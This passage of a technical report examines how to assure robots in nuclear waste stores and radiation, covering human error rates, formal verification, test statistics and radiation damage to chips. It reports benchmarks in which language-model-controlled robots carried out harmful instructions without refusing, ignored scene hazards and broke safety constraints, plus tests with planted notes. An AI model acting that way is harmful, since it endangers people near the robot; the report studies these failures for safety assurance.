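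The largest source of wrong results was failure to clear iron fragments off the polishing robot in time. The next largest was the technician rejecting a crack that the robot had correctly identified. Adding a second technician to check these decisions reduced the rate of wrong results to 0.75%, half the manual rate. The reduction would be smaller if the second technician usually agreed with the first, which may well happen when both see the same video and the second knows the first's verdict.

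These figures come from a model rather than a count of accidents or missed cracks, and some of the inputs are doubtful. The robots' failure rate is based on a Chinese regulation that requires an average of at least 50,000 hours between failures. That is 2 failures per 100,000 hours, but the article uses 2 per million, which is ten times too low. It also treats the hourly rate as the probability of failing at a step, however long the step takes. The human figures match the experts' ratings only if every crew works together "very efficiently", but the experts chose "efficiently". Using their actual rating would double the human error probabilities in both versions.

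Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CREAM gives the same error rate for two minutes of polishing as for two hours. They also assume that the software finds 99% of cracks and that 90% of its alarms are correct. The finding that robots reduce accidents is fairly robust, because it follows mainly from keeping people off scaffolding inside a tank. The finding about wrong results could easily change with better data. It is mainly useful for identifying the iron fragments and the rejected alarms as the places to improve the design.

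### When the handover itself fails

The calculations so far have counted failures by the robot and by the person, but control can also be lost when it passes from one to the other. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, a paper for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, consider this the main hazard of sharing control in a nuclear plant. They argue that high levels of automation are acceptable only if the risk of transferring control, in either direction, is acceptable.

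Their example is a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, a power station in the United States. Staff did not finish switching the control rods from automatic to manual control, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. This incident supports their argument better than the paper they cite to show that takeovers are highly risky. That paper is about a "takeover catastrophe" caused by large language models.

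Mascherona and colleagues used systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for identifying how each control action could be unsafe, for instance by being missing, coming too late or stopping too soon. They applied it to two arrangements, one in which person and machine share control and one in which the machine has control under constant supervision. The machine may request help only when the process has reached a critical phase, or stop monitoring before the person has finished taking over. The person may take over without understanding the current state of the plant, or hand control back while warning signs remain. The causes they list include failed sensors, gaps in the AI's training data, too much or too little trust, and badly designed displays.

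The analysis contains no probabilities and has not yet been applied to a real case. Reactor start-up is the suggested first case. The analysis does show that the calculation for the waste store should include failed takeovers. Suppose that the robot drives towards a barrel on 1 round in 100, that the supervisor notices 9 times out of 10, and that 1 takeover in 20 goes wrong. Unnoticed errors then cause 1 collision per 1,000 rounds, and failed takeovers add another 0.45. An estimate that assumes the supervisor prevents every collision they notice coming would leave out almost a third of the total.

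### Putting a person in a formal model

Formal verification can cover the person as well as the robot. The modeller describes the person as a set of states, such as watching, distracted and taking over, with rules for moving between them, and can give each move a probability. A program called a probabilistic model checker then works through every possible sequence of moves by person and robot and calculates the probability of a given outcome.

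*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) estimates the combined reliability of a person and a robot that hands them a table leg. The robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body. It picks up the leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person answers, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot lets go only if its sensors show that the person's gaze, hand position and pull are all correct. The researchers required at least 95% of handovers to succeed for factory use and at least 60% for research use.

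One study estimated the handover success rate with a formal model, a simulation that ran the robot's real control code, and experiments in which ten volunteers each did ten handovers. At first, the three methods gave different results.

| Method | First estimate | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% (100 runs) | 87.8% (500 runs) |
| Experiments | 88% (100 handovers) | No change |

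The simulated robot often dropped the leg, which the formal model did not allow for. In tests, the real robot dropped it in only 3 of 100 attempts, so the simulation was too pessimistic. The experiments also showed that the robot did not register a gentle pull in 7 handovers and lost track of where the leg was in 3. The researchers gave the simulated leg more realistic physical properties, made the simulated person sometimes pull more gently, and added the tracking errors to the simulation.

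Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model barely changed its estimate. The model drew a new random error at every reading, so a robot that missed a pull would almost certainly detect it a moment later. On the real robot, a pull that was too gentle to detect at one reading was still too gentle at the next. The model therefore treated failures with a shared cause as unrelated, which is the same mistake as multiplying the error rates of the barrel robot and its supervisor. The estimate fell to 90.0% when the researchers allowed only one reading per handover, and to 88.2% when they also included dropped legs.

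The larger set of simulations also exposed a crash in the control software, which had no instructions for what to do if its movement planner failed to respond in time. The crash happened once in 500 runs and never in the experiments. Including it brought the formal model's estimate to 88.0%, the probability that none of the four failures occurs (0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998).

The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted both models to match the experiments. They acknowledge that this agreement overstates the simulator's accuracy. A result of 88 successes out of 100 is also compatible with a true success rate from about 80% to 93%, and individual volunteers' scores ranged from 6 to 10 out of 10. It seems safe to conclude that the robot fell short of 95%. The disagreements were more informative, because they led the researchers to find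 a false assumption in each model.

The study shows less about human error. The formal model could represent a distracted person, but Webster and colleagues set the probability of distraction to zero and assumed that the person always behaved correctly. The volunteers had practised and been told to cooperate, so no experiment tested the requirement that the robot must not let go when the person isn't ready. The formal model gave a 100% probability of meeting this requirement, but it also assumed that the sensors never mistake an unready person for a ready one. An assessor who saw only the 100% figure might take it as proof that the robot meets the requirement.

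Different methods also cover different hazards. The robot sometimes broke its speed limit at the start, in 20 of 98 experiments and 63 of 500 simulations, but the formal model did not represent speed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, which includes the handover among its case studies, describes a similar gap with a robot arm for catching space debris, where some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

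### Do control-room figures apply to robots?

All of these calculations need human error rates, but the published rates come from other kinds of work, a weakness that Bell and Swain largely concede. Most of the handbook's figures are extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that seemed to require similar behaviour. The ranges around them come from judgement and are not statistical confidence limits. Unless otherwise stated, the figures assume an experienced worker under normal conditions and without protective clothing. Hardly any of these assumptions held for the masked crew who put the pipes in the wrong order at Fukushima.

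Bell and Swain also had little information about errors in interpretation and decision-making, tasks that make up much of a robot supervisor's work. French (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, adds that no method had yet combined what researchers know about individuals, teams and organisations into one risk assessment.

The usual reply is that rough figures can still show which design is better. Swain and Guttmann considered their probabilities adequate only for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant and for "gross comparisons" between plants. The final version of their handbook, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, also aims to help users recognise equipment and procedures that make errors more likely. Analysts can try a range of values to see whether their decision changes, which Bell and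 Swain call a sensitivity analysis.

Suppose the waste store can afford either better training, which would halve the supervisor's basic miss rate, or a second camera, which would reduce dependence from high to low. The robot still passes 1 damaged barrel in 100. The table shows how many damaged barrels per 1,000 would get past both the robot and the supervisor.

| Supervisor's basic miss rate | No change | Better training | Second camera |
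|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.1 | 5.05 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 5.25 | 1.45 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 6.25 | 5.25 |

The camera is the better choice in every row, and remains so until the basic miss rate reaches about 64%. It is still better in all three rows if it reduces dependence only to moderate. The site can therefore choose the camera without knowing how good its supervisors are, provided that it gives them a different view, which a second camera behind the same dirty window would not.

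This reply works for choosing between designs, but not for showing that a design is safe enough. The figures for the second camera alone range from 0.7 to 5.25 per 1,000. If the site has promised its regulator no more than 1 in 1,000, borrowed error rates can't be used to tell whether it will meet that limit.

The most useful number is the share of the robot's misses that the supervisor also misses, and the site can measure it. The site could collect photographs of damaged barrels that the robot wrongly passed, mix them into several weeks of ordinary work with the robot's "sound" labels attached, and count how many the supervisor misses. If the supervisor misses 22 out of 40, the true rate is probably between 40% and 69%. That range is wide, but it comes from the site's own supervisor judging images that the robot got wrong, so it already includes the dependence between their errors that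 THERP's formulas have to assume.

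## What evidence is needed when no operator is involved?

A supervisor might catch only half of the waste-store robot's mistakes, but without one, every damaged barrel that the robot labels "sound" stays where it is until a later round, when the robot may make the same mistake again.

The site also loses the person who could deal with situations nobody had planned for. An operator who sees smoke on the screen can respond without a rule about smoke. Engineers can partly replace the operator's check on faults with extra sensors and monitoring software, but the operator's judgement is harder to replace.

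### The leaking barrel

In the leaking-barrel example from Fisher and colleagues, a competent inspector might work out within a minute what the liquid is, what to do and whom to tell, perhaps by remembering that it rained last night and looking up at the roof. If a robot does the inspection alone, its designers have to settle all this beforehand.

A camera can't identify the liquid, because contaminated water looks like clean water. A radiation detector helps only if the liquid raises the reading noticeably above the level from the surrounding barrels. Alpha radiation, which some nuclear waste gives off, travels only a few centimetres in air, so the robot might have to hold a detector almost against the puddle to detect it.

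The robot doesn't need to identify the liquid if some action is acceptable whether or not it is contaminated. Suppose that driving through contaminated liquid is 100 times as bad as sending someone to check a puddle. Crossing then makes sense only if the chance of contamination is below 1%. If the robot can't establish that the chance is that low, it should photograph the puddle from where it stands and back out the way it came.

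This rule has drawbacks. If the roof drips every week, the robot will abandon every round, the barrels beyond the puddle will go uninspected, and staff will learn to ignore the reports. Retreat may also be impossible because the liquid has already reached the wheels or lies between the robot and the door. The designers must then choose whether to leave the robot in the liquid or let it spread the liquid along the aisle.

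The robot's message has to reach someone who can act on it at that hour. The robot also needs an instruction for when nobody acknowledges the message or the link is down. Anyone working in the next aisle should be warned before the control room, so a siren on the robot may be more useful than an email. Fisher and colleagues also ask whether the robot should classify a person it meets as a worker or an intruder. It doesn't need to make this distinction if it stops for everyone and reports anyone it did not expect, but the site has to decide who may see the pictures.

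The designers have written a list of permitted decisions, which engineers can check, but still have no answer for cases outside the list. For example, the liquid might be leaking from the robot's own battery, in which case backing away would leave a trail through the store.

A robot without an operator also needs another way to detect its own faults. If the camera freezes on a picture of a dry floor, an operator may notice that the picture hasn't changed although the wheels are turning. An unattended robot needs software that makes this comparison, and someone has to test that software with a frozen camera.

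### What a record without failures proves

The obvious way to gain confidence in the robot is to run it many times and see whether it fails. Suppose that it fails on a fraction p of its missions. The probability of completing n independent missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%. For large n, this gives a simple rule:

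Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Missions without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one mission a week |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 5.6% | 1 year |
| 300 | 1% | 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 577 years |

Showing that the robot fails on no more than 1 mission in 1,000 takes about 3,000 missions without a failure, or 58 years. If it fails once in that time, the site needs about 4,750 missions in total, or 91 years. Even a robot that fails only once in 10,000 missions on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 3,000.

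Ten identical robots could finish the 3,000 missions in less than six years, but the missions count in full only if they are independent. If the robots share a software error that appears when the clocks change, they will all fail on the same night. Repeating one route past the same barrels also provides less evidence than the same number of independent missions.

The missions must be representative too. If a leak occurs on 1 round in 500, then 3,000 rounds will include about six leaks. Even if the robot handles all six correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate with leaks is 39%. An excellent overall record could therefore show very little about how the robot responds to leaks.

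The test also has to detect every failure. An operator would probably report that the robot had brushed against a barrel, but an unattended robot may log the same round as successful. The test therefore needs independent cameras or a person to inspect the barrels afterwards, at least on a sample of rounds.

Finally, the robot must stay the same. Strictly speaking, each software update creates a new robot and restarts the count. With one update a month and one mission a week, each version completes about four missions, which gives an upper bound of 53%. The manufacturer may be right to argue that an update changed only the screen layout and can't have affected the driving, but a site that accepts this is relying on evidence about the software's structure as well as the mission count. The argument is much weaker for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change its response to any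 picture.

### One rule, checked in three ways

Engineers can learn more from a small number of trials if they also check the robot's rules directly. *Safe-ROS*, published in November 2025, applies formal verification, testing and runtime monitoring to one rule for a waste-store robot. If the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately.

The robot is a Scout Mini, and its main control system uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of software for connecting a robot's parts. The main control system works out the robot's position, plans a route and issues drive commands. A separate safety system reads the laser measurements, and its only instruction is to send a stop signal when an obstacle is too close. A small program called an interceptor passes drive commands to the motors until it receives that signal, then replaces them with a command for zero speed.

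For the formal verification, the researchers used a tool to translate the rule into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always or eventually happen. A model checker then confirmed that whenever the safety program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped.

"Eventually" is much weaker than the "immediately" in the original rule. The model checker can't handle explicit time limits, so a robot that pushed a barrel for a minute before stopping would satisfy the property. At 0.3 metres per second, a robot covers 5 centimetres in a sixth of a second. The laser, the software and the brakes would all have to act within that time, and the proof doesn't show that they can.

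The researchers also modelled the interceptor in Dafny, a programming language made for proving properties of programs, and proved that the model sends only zero speeds after a stop request and otherwise leaves commands unchanged. The robot runs a Python version, which could contain mistakes that the proof doesn't rule out.

In simulation, the robot had to visit three inspection points in a model waste store and return. The safety system stopped it so often that the researchers adjusted the route planner, and the system still had to intervene several times after that. The proofs could not have revealed this problem because they did not cover the route planner. In a laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped in every case, but the paper doesn't give the number of cases, so a reader can't calculate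 an upper bound on the failure rate.

In service, the safety system would act as the runtime monitor. It could stop the robot in situations that neither the proofs nor the tests covered, provided the laser detected the obstacle. The published code compares the shortest laser reading with 5 centimetres. The laser measures from its own position, so an assessor would also need to know how far the robot's front extends beyond the laser.

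The safety system shares its laser and computer with the main control system, so one fault could affect both. The researchers want separate hardware in a final version. They admit that a hardware cut-off could enforce this rule. The extra software would be more useful for tasks a cut-off can't do, such as guiding the robot back to a door, but they have not built that yet. They warn that a robot stopped near a hazard may not be safe.

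The same approach would work for part of the leaking-barrel problem. Engineers could prove that the robot never drives forward after its software has registered unknown liquid ahead. They could also add puddles to the simulated store and use a monitor to block any forward command that broke this rule. But the proof would not show that the software recognises puddles.

### Adding deadlines and people

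A formal model can include deadlines if engineers choose a suitable method. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) verifies the safety controller of a farm robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes. The paper uses a hazard analysis to develop five rules based on how close a person is and whether the person has training. If a trained person is at medium distance, the robot sounds an alarm and slows down, but if the person is untrained, it turns off the light and stops.

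The formal specification requires the controller to respond within two units of time. The researchers used software to turn formal requirements into runtime monitors, which can stop the robot or sound an alarm. They feed data from real work, including near misses, back into the hazard analysis. This data partly replaces what an operator would have reported.

The robot's image classifier was right 94% of the time in laboratory tests, well above the 70% that the risk analysis required. But even a perfect proof about the controller doesn't help if the classifier labels an untrained visitor as trained. Adam and colleagues mention a literature review in which only 8% of the relevant papers combined model checking before use with monitoring during use.

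They also use safety integrity levels, an industrial scale on which each step up cuts the permitted probability of failure by a factor of ten. Demonstrating each step by testing alone would take about ten times as many failure-free trials, which is one reason engineers want proofs for the parts where proof is possible.

### Why learned components resist proof

The software that recognises a puddle is likely to be a neural network. Engineers cannot prove that it will always recognise one, because a proof needs a precise specification and nobody can write a complete formula for what a puddle looks like. They can prove smaller properties, for example that the network still detects the puddle in one photograph if every pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Such a proof is only weak evidence that the network will recognise a different puddle under a flickering lamp.

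Fisher and colleagues describe problems with each method. Formal verification takes a lot of computing because the networks are large. Software testing can measure how much of a network the test pictures exercised, but it is unclear how that figure relates to safety. Statistical methods may miss rare cases. It is also unclear how to use any of these results in an argument that the whole robot is safe.

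How much engineers can verify depends on the robot's design. If a neural network only detects liquid and a written rule decides what to do next, engineers can verify the rule and test the detector separately. With end-to-end machine learning, Fisher and colleagues expect only limited detailed verification to be possible.

### When a language model plans the robot's actions

A robot can also use a large language model to plan its work, turning an instruction such as "check the barrels and deal with anything unusual" into steps. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and written instructions into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses both. One model plans tasks lasting several minutes and checks progress, and another moves the robot's body.

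Such a robot might handle the leaking barrel better than one with a short list of rules. The model may have learned that roofs leak, that batteries leak, and that people should stay away from unknown liquids. But engineers can no longer list the robot's possible decisions, and a small change in the wording of the instruction could change the plan. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to update it without anyone at the site doing anything, and each update would restart the count of missions.

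Without an operator, it also becomes more important to consider harm other than collisions. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot arm can avoid every collision and still put a phone in water. A rule about distances would not prevent this.

Zhu and colleagues tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real robot arm. Depending on the task, the robot should refuse a dangerous instruction, find a safe route, stop when a cat jumps into the laundry basket it is about to fill, ignore a planted note, or remember that a pan has been on the heat. The researchers counted a run as harmful if it caused harm or created a clear risk of it, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%.

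The researchers chose hazardous situations, and most rounds of a waste store contain none, so these figures don't mean that a robot would cause harm on one ordinary job in ten. They are more like the robot's success rate with leaks than its success rate over all missions, and the rate with leaks is the more useful figure when a robot has no operator.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested coding agents (AI systems that write and run their own programs) as controllers of a robot arm. Some of their 36 tasks were harmless requests that became dangerous because of the scene, such as wiping a power strip when the only cloth is wet or switching on an induction cooker with an empty pot on it. Depending on the model and its settings, 70.59% to 100% of these requests ended in an unsafe state. The percentages are consistent with only 17 such tasks, so small differences between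 models mean little.

None of the models refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded run. With more reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate of unsafe outcomes on these requests rose from 71% to 94%. Sun and Zhang attribute this to more capable agents being more likely to finish a harmful task. A clumsy robot sometimes avoids an accident because it drops a cloth, but that protection disappears as robots improve.

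Two earlier tests found similar weaknesses in older models. The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025) describes tests in which every language model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on the governance of robots, every major model in Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke safety constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

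Robots can appear to perform much better on normal work. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a humanoid robot using Google DeepMind's newest models sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The company did not disclose the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 86% to over 99%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. Failing to sort a bracket is also usually harmless, so neither result would measure the rate of dangerous failures.

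The same report says that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts to trick it into unsafe behaviour in another Google DeepMind test. Argon was also one of the six models in Zhu and colleagues' study, all of which had harm rates of at least 9%. A model that is good at detecting disguised requests can still miss a physical hazard such as a wet cloth.

Current tests also leave out much of what an unattended robot would face. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviews them and finds none that cover faults occurring at set times or changing disturbances, and none that measure the full time from a hazard to a safe response on a real robot. That time determines whether the barrel robot stops before the puddle.

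### Safeguards that use AI and safeguards that don't

Google DeepMind doesn't rely on the model alone either. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but together able to prevent most accidents. The semantic layer covers the meaning of an action, the physical layer covers hazards such as collisions, and the operational layer covers how people use the robot. Parada says the planning model in Gemini Robotics 2 can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone gets too close.

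Google DeepMind limits how far customers should rely on this function. It described a similar function in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the information sheet for the planning model, prohibits safety-critical uses, including any where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. That seems to rule out most work among barrels of radioactive waste. For the on-robot version of its action model, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends layered safeguards. The company's own evaluation mainly covered standing, two-armed robots and left out the risks of mobile ones.

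Zhu and colleagues built their safeguards outside the planning model. A task gate checks the instruction before planning starts, an action gate checks each proposed action, and a commit gate checks certain steps within an action, such as opening the gripper or pouring. Each gate sends the current camera images to a second AI model, which gives the proposal a safety score. The robot can proceed only if the score is above a set threshold.

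The checks were too slow at first. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds for each check, and a task needed at least ten. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second would travel 6 metres during one check, so it would have to stop and wait. The researchers therefore switched to faster models that only give scores or choose between options.

The gates reduced harm with all six planning models, and four of the six caused no harm on the real robot. But there were only 13 physical tasks, so even these four could still cause harm on up to about 21% of similar tasks. The gates are also learned components, and they use the same camera images and written safety policy as the planner. A smeared lens could mislead both, just as it could mislead the barrel robot and its supervisor.

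The simulation was misleading in one respect. When people were near the real robot, some models became so cautious that they struggled to do the task, although they had worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes. The models erred on the side of safety, but this is another example of the gap between simulation and reality.

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. Researchers quoted by the GRASP Lab, including one who co-authored a study with Barez, recommend clearer written rules for the models, checks at several stages, and training data about safety. These proposals are compatible. A second AI model might notice a hazard that a brake can't detect, such as a wet cloth, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

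A waste store suits independent protection better than a kitchen does, because its owner knows most of the hazards. The robot shouldn't go fast, touch a barrel or leave its aisles, and simple devices can enforce all three limits. A moisture sensor in front of the wheels could cut the motors when the robot reaches a puddle, without identifying the liquid. The language model could then choose which barrel to photograph again, and a bad choice would usually waste time rather than cause an accident. These guards contribute more to a safety case the stronger the evidence is that the model can't switch them off or change their limits.

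### People who return to the machine

A robot with no operator still needs people to install it, clean its sensors, replace its parts and free it when it gets stuck. These people often approach it when something has already gone wrong. In January 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, to fetch parts because the automatic retrieval system wasn't working properly. One of the system's machines was still running, and it struck and killed him.

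Larry Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them, and in 78% the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power. Many of these victims were doing maintenance on a robot. Layne found the cases by searching official records for keywords, so the count may miss deaths whose records didn't mention a robot.

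Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with finger amputations and fractures among the main injuries. Mobile robots caused the other 23, and most of those injuries were broken legs. Neither study can show whether maintenance is more dangerous per hour than ordinary work, because nobody recorded how long people spent near the robots.

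Individual cases show that set-up is dangerous too. In 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, crushed a contractor who was helping to install it. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea killed a technician who was checking its sensor before a test run. According to news reports, the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers. Ordinary production runs would probably not have revealed this failure, because a technician was unlikely to be where a box should be.

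A record of failure-free missions also provides little evidence about the safety of people who enter the aisle. If someone enters to service or free the barrel robot once every 50 rounds, 3,000 rounds include only 60 such visits. Even if nobody is hurt on any of them, the upper bound on the chance of an injury per visit is still about 5%. An assessor can get better evidence by watching a technician do the whole job and checking that the motors stay unpowered until the technician has left the aisle, even if the software commands them to move.

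## What changes when the robot works in radiation or extreme heat?

The waste-store robot in the earlier examples stayed the same between rounds unless somebody updated it. Radiation and heat change a robot while it works, so one that passed every test last month may fail today. They also make it dangerous for anyone to go in and fetch the robot.

### What radiation does to a robot

Gradual damage depends on the total dose. Radiation frees electric charge inside a chip, and some of it stays trapped in the thin insulating layers of the transistors. The transistors then leak current or need a different voltage to switch, and eventually the chip stops working. Restarting the robot doesn't reverse the damage. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* says radiation can also affect a robot's metals, the plastic around its wires and the lubricants in its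 joints.

Sudden errors come from single particles. A fast proton, or a neutron that hits an atom in the chip, can leave a dense trail of charge that flips a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1. The chip usually still works afterward, but the robot may crash or keep running with a wrong value. Gamma rays, the main threat to electronics in a waste store, rarely cause such errors because they spread their charge too thinly. Bit errors matter more in space and near used or melted nuclear fuel, which also gives off neutrons.

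Radiation produces bright specks in a camera's picture that change from frame to frame. As the dose builds up, the picture deteriorates and ordinary glass lenses turn brown. In February 2017, TEPCO pulled a cleaning robot out of Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi after about two hours because its camera picture had darkened. The company used the noise in the picture to estimate a dose rate of up to 650 sieverts an hour, give or take 30%.

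A robot's radiation dose is, strictly, measured in grays. The gray measures absorbed energy, and one gray is one joule per kilogram. The sievert weights that energy by the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, to reflect the risk to a person's health. For gamma rays the two numbers are nearly equal, so people often mix them up. *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (2025), for example, gives robots' exposure in sieverts. One gray of alpha radiation, however, counts as 20 sieverts because it does so much harm inside the body, even though a sheet of paper can stop it and it hardly reaches a robot's circuits from outside.

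### How much the parts can take

In *Radiation tolerance of a small COTS single board computer for mobile robots*, West, Knapp and colleagues (2022) tested the UP Core, a computer smaller than a playing card that is popular in low-cost nuclear robots. They put five running boards, one at a time, next to a cobalt-60 gamma source and recorded when each sent its last message. The boards failed at 103 to 117 grays, with an average of 111. None showed intermittent faults beforehand, and restarting didn't revive them. Some worked again at a higher supply voltage, which suggested that the circuit that powers the other parts had failed before the processor did.

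Other tests also suggest that the main chip is often not the weakest part. *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* reports an initial limit of about 190 grays for the Jetson Orin AGX, a computer module that often runs AI in robots. It describes voltage regulators and memory as likely to be more sensitive than the central chip. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, exposed one of Google's AI chips to a proton beam. Its memory began to behave abnormally after 20 grays, while the other tests ran correctly up to 150 grays.

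Boston Dynamics says that Spot, its four-legged inspection robot, absorbed 413 rem of gamma radiation without a failure. The rem is an older unit of health risk, and 413 rem corresponds here to about 4 grays, which could kill a person but is a small dose for electronics. The company points out that the test did not reach Spot's limit.

Japanese researchers have built a Wi-Fi receiver that still worked after 500,000 grays of radiation, according to The Debrief's *This New Invention Will Let Robots Work Directly Inside a Failed Nuclear Reactor*. They used fewer and larger transistors, which leaves less room for trapped charge.

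| Hardware | Test result | Time to reach that dose at 10 grays an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Spot, whole robot | No failure at about 4 grays | 25 minutes |
| Google AI chip, memory | First irregularities at 20 grays | 2 hours |
| UP Core computer | Failure at 103 to 117 grays | 10 to 12 hours |
| Google AI chip, other functions | No permanent failure at 150 grays | 15 hours |
| Jetson Orin AGX | Operation limited to about 190 grays | 19 hours |
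| Hardened Wi-Fi receiver | Still working at 500,000 grays | Nearly 6 years |

The rows aren't a fair ranking of the machines, because the tests used different kinds of radiation and some stopped before anything broke. A robot also needs all its essential parts to work, so the hardened receiver won't help if the computer has failed.

Engineers can use hardened processors or add shielding. According to West and colleagues, hardened processors tolerate 1,000 to 10,000 grays, but they cost about a thousand times as much as ordinary ones and have less computing power. With shielding, each added layer of the same thickness blocks the same share of the remaining gamma rays, so large reductions need thick walls. West and colleagues calculate that a 0.8-kilogram tungsten box would cut an UP Core's dose from caesium-137 by 40%. Protecting the board in a field that delivers 10,000 grays would take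 17.4 kilograms, and a common small robot can carry only 20 kilograms. Barry Lennox, who also worked on those tests, told UST Media that a very simple mobile robot would need 20 kilograms of tungsten, mainly to protect its small processing board.

### Working out a dose budget

Suppose a robot's parts survive 100 grays, the dose rate is 10 grays an hour from the entrance onwards, and the robot needs an hour to reach the job and an hour to get back. With a safety factor of two, its designers allow it only 50 grays.

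Working time = tolerated dose ÷ (safety factor × dose rate) − travel time both ways

That gives 100 ÷ (2 × 10) − 2, or 3 hours of work. The robot has to start back within 4 hours of entering.

The working time depends heavily on the dose rate. At 15 grays an hour, it falls to 1 hour 20 minutes, and at 25 grays an hour the robot would have to turn round as soon as it arrived. If the dose rate were 10 grays an hour at the job but only 2 along the route, the robot could work for 4 hours 36 minutes. *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (2026) describes how a robot can estimate where a source is, so that its users can plan a route with less exposure. Close to a single small source, doubling the distance from it cuts the dose rate to a quarter, but an inspection robot takes worse photographs from farther away.

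The 50-gray limit covers the electronics' whole working life, so a robot that has reached it can't go in again until someone replaces the electronics. West and colleagues applied the same reasoning to routine inspection of stored waste. They assumed exposure to 0.1 grays an hour for five hours a day, and limited the UP Core computer to 74 grays, which includes a safety factor of 1.5. The computer would last 148 working days, or about 30 weeks, but they wanted it to last a year. Replacing it more often would be cheap, at less than £150 a board, but someone would have to retrieve and decontaminate the robot each time.

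The robot also has to measure its dose in the right place. In the source-finding study, the detector sits on the head of a robot dog, and the robot's body blocks some of the gamma rays depending on which way it faces. Such a detector could record a low dose while the computer on the other side of the body receives a higher one. A cautious designer would put a dosimeter beside the most vulnerable part.

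### Neural networks in a particle beam

Radiation can also cause bit errors at any time, and the dose budget doesn't cover them. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a small computer board in a proton beam while it ran a neural network that classifies pictures. The program stopped seven times. Restarting the program was enough in two cases, and the board needed a reboot or reset in four. In the remaining case, the board recovered only after the researchers switched off both the beam and the power.

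In two other cases, the network kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer case, it classified 61 pictures correctly and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten images showed a bird. The answers arrived at the usual pace, the program reported no error, the power readings were normal, and a memory test had passed just before the batch. Only a comparison with the correct answers revealed the fault. The researchers can't say how long the fault would have lasted, because the experiment reloaded the network after every batch.

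The equivalent fault in the waste store would be a network that labels every barrel "sound". Most barrels are sound, so a supervisor might notice nothing odd for weeks. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the system's answers as well as whether it is running. The robot could carry a few stored photographs of damaged barrels and pass one through the network every minute. A network stuck on "sound" would fail the next check, though a subtler error might go undetected.

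Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found about one silent error per 0.17 grays of protons. At that rate, a robot would make about 300 silent errors by the time it reached a dose limit of 50 grays. Gamma radiation would cause far fewer, so this rate is a poor guide to the risk in a waste store, and an assessor needs to know the type of radiation as well as the dose. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) cites earlier work which found that two commercial AI chips were suitable only for short missions in low Earth orbit. Several processors can check one another, but they use more power, and a robot's battery can supply little extra.

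### What heat does

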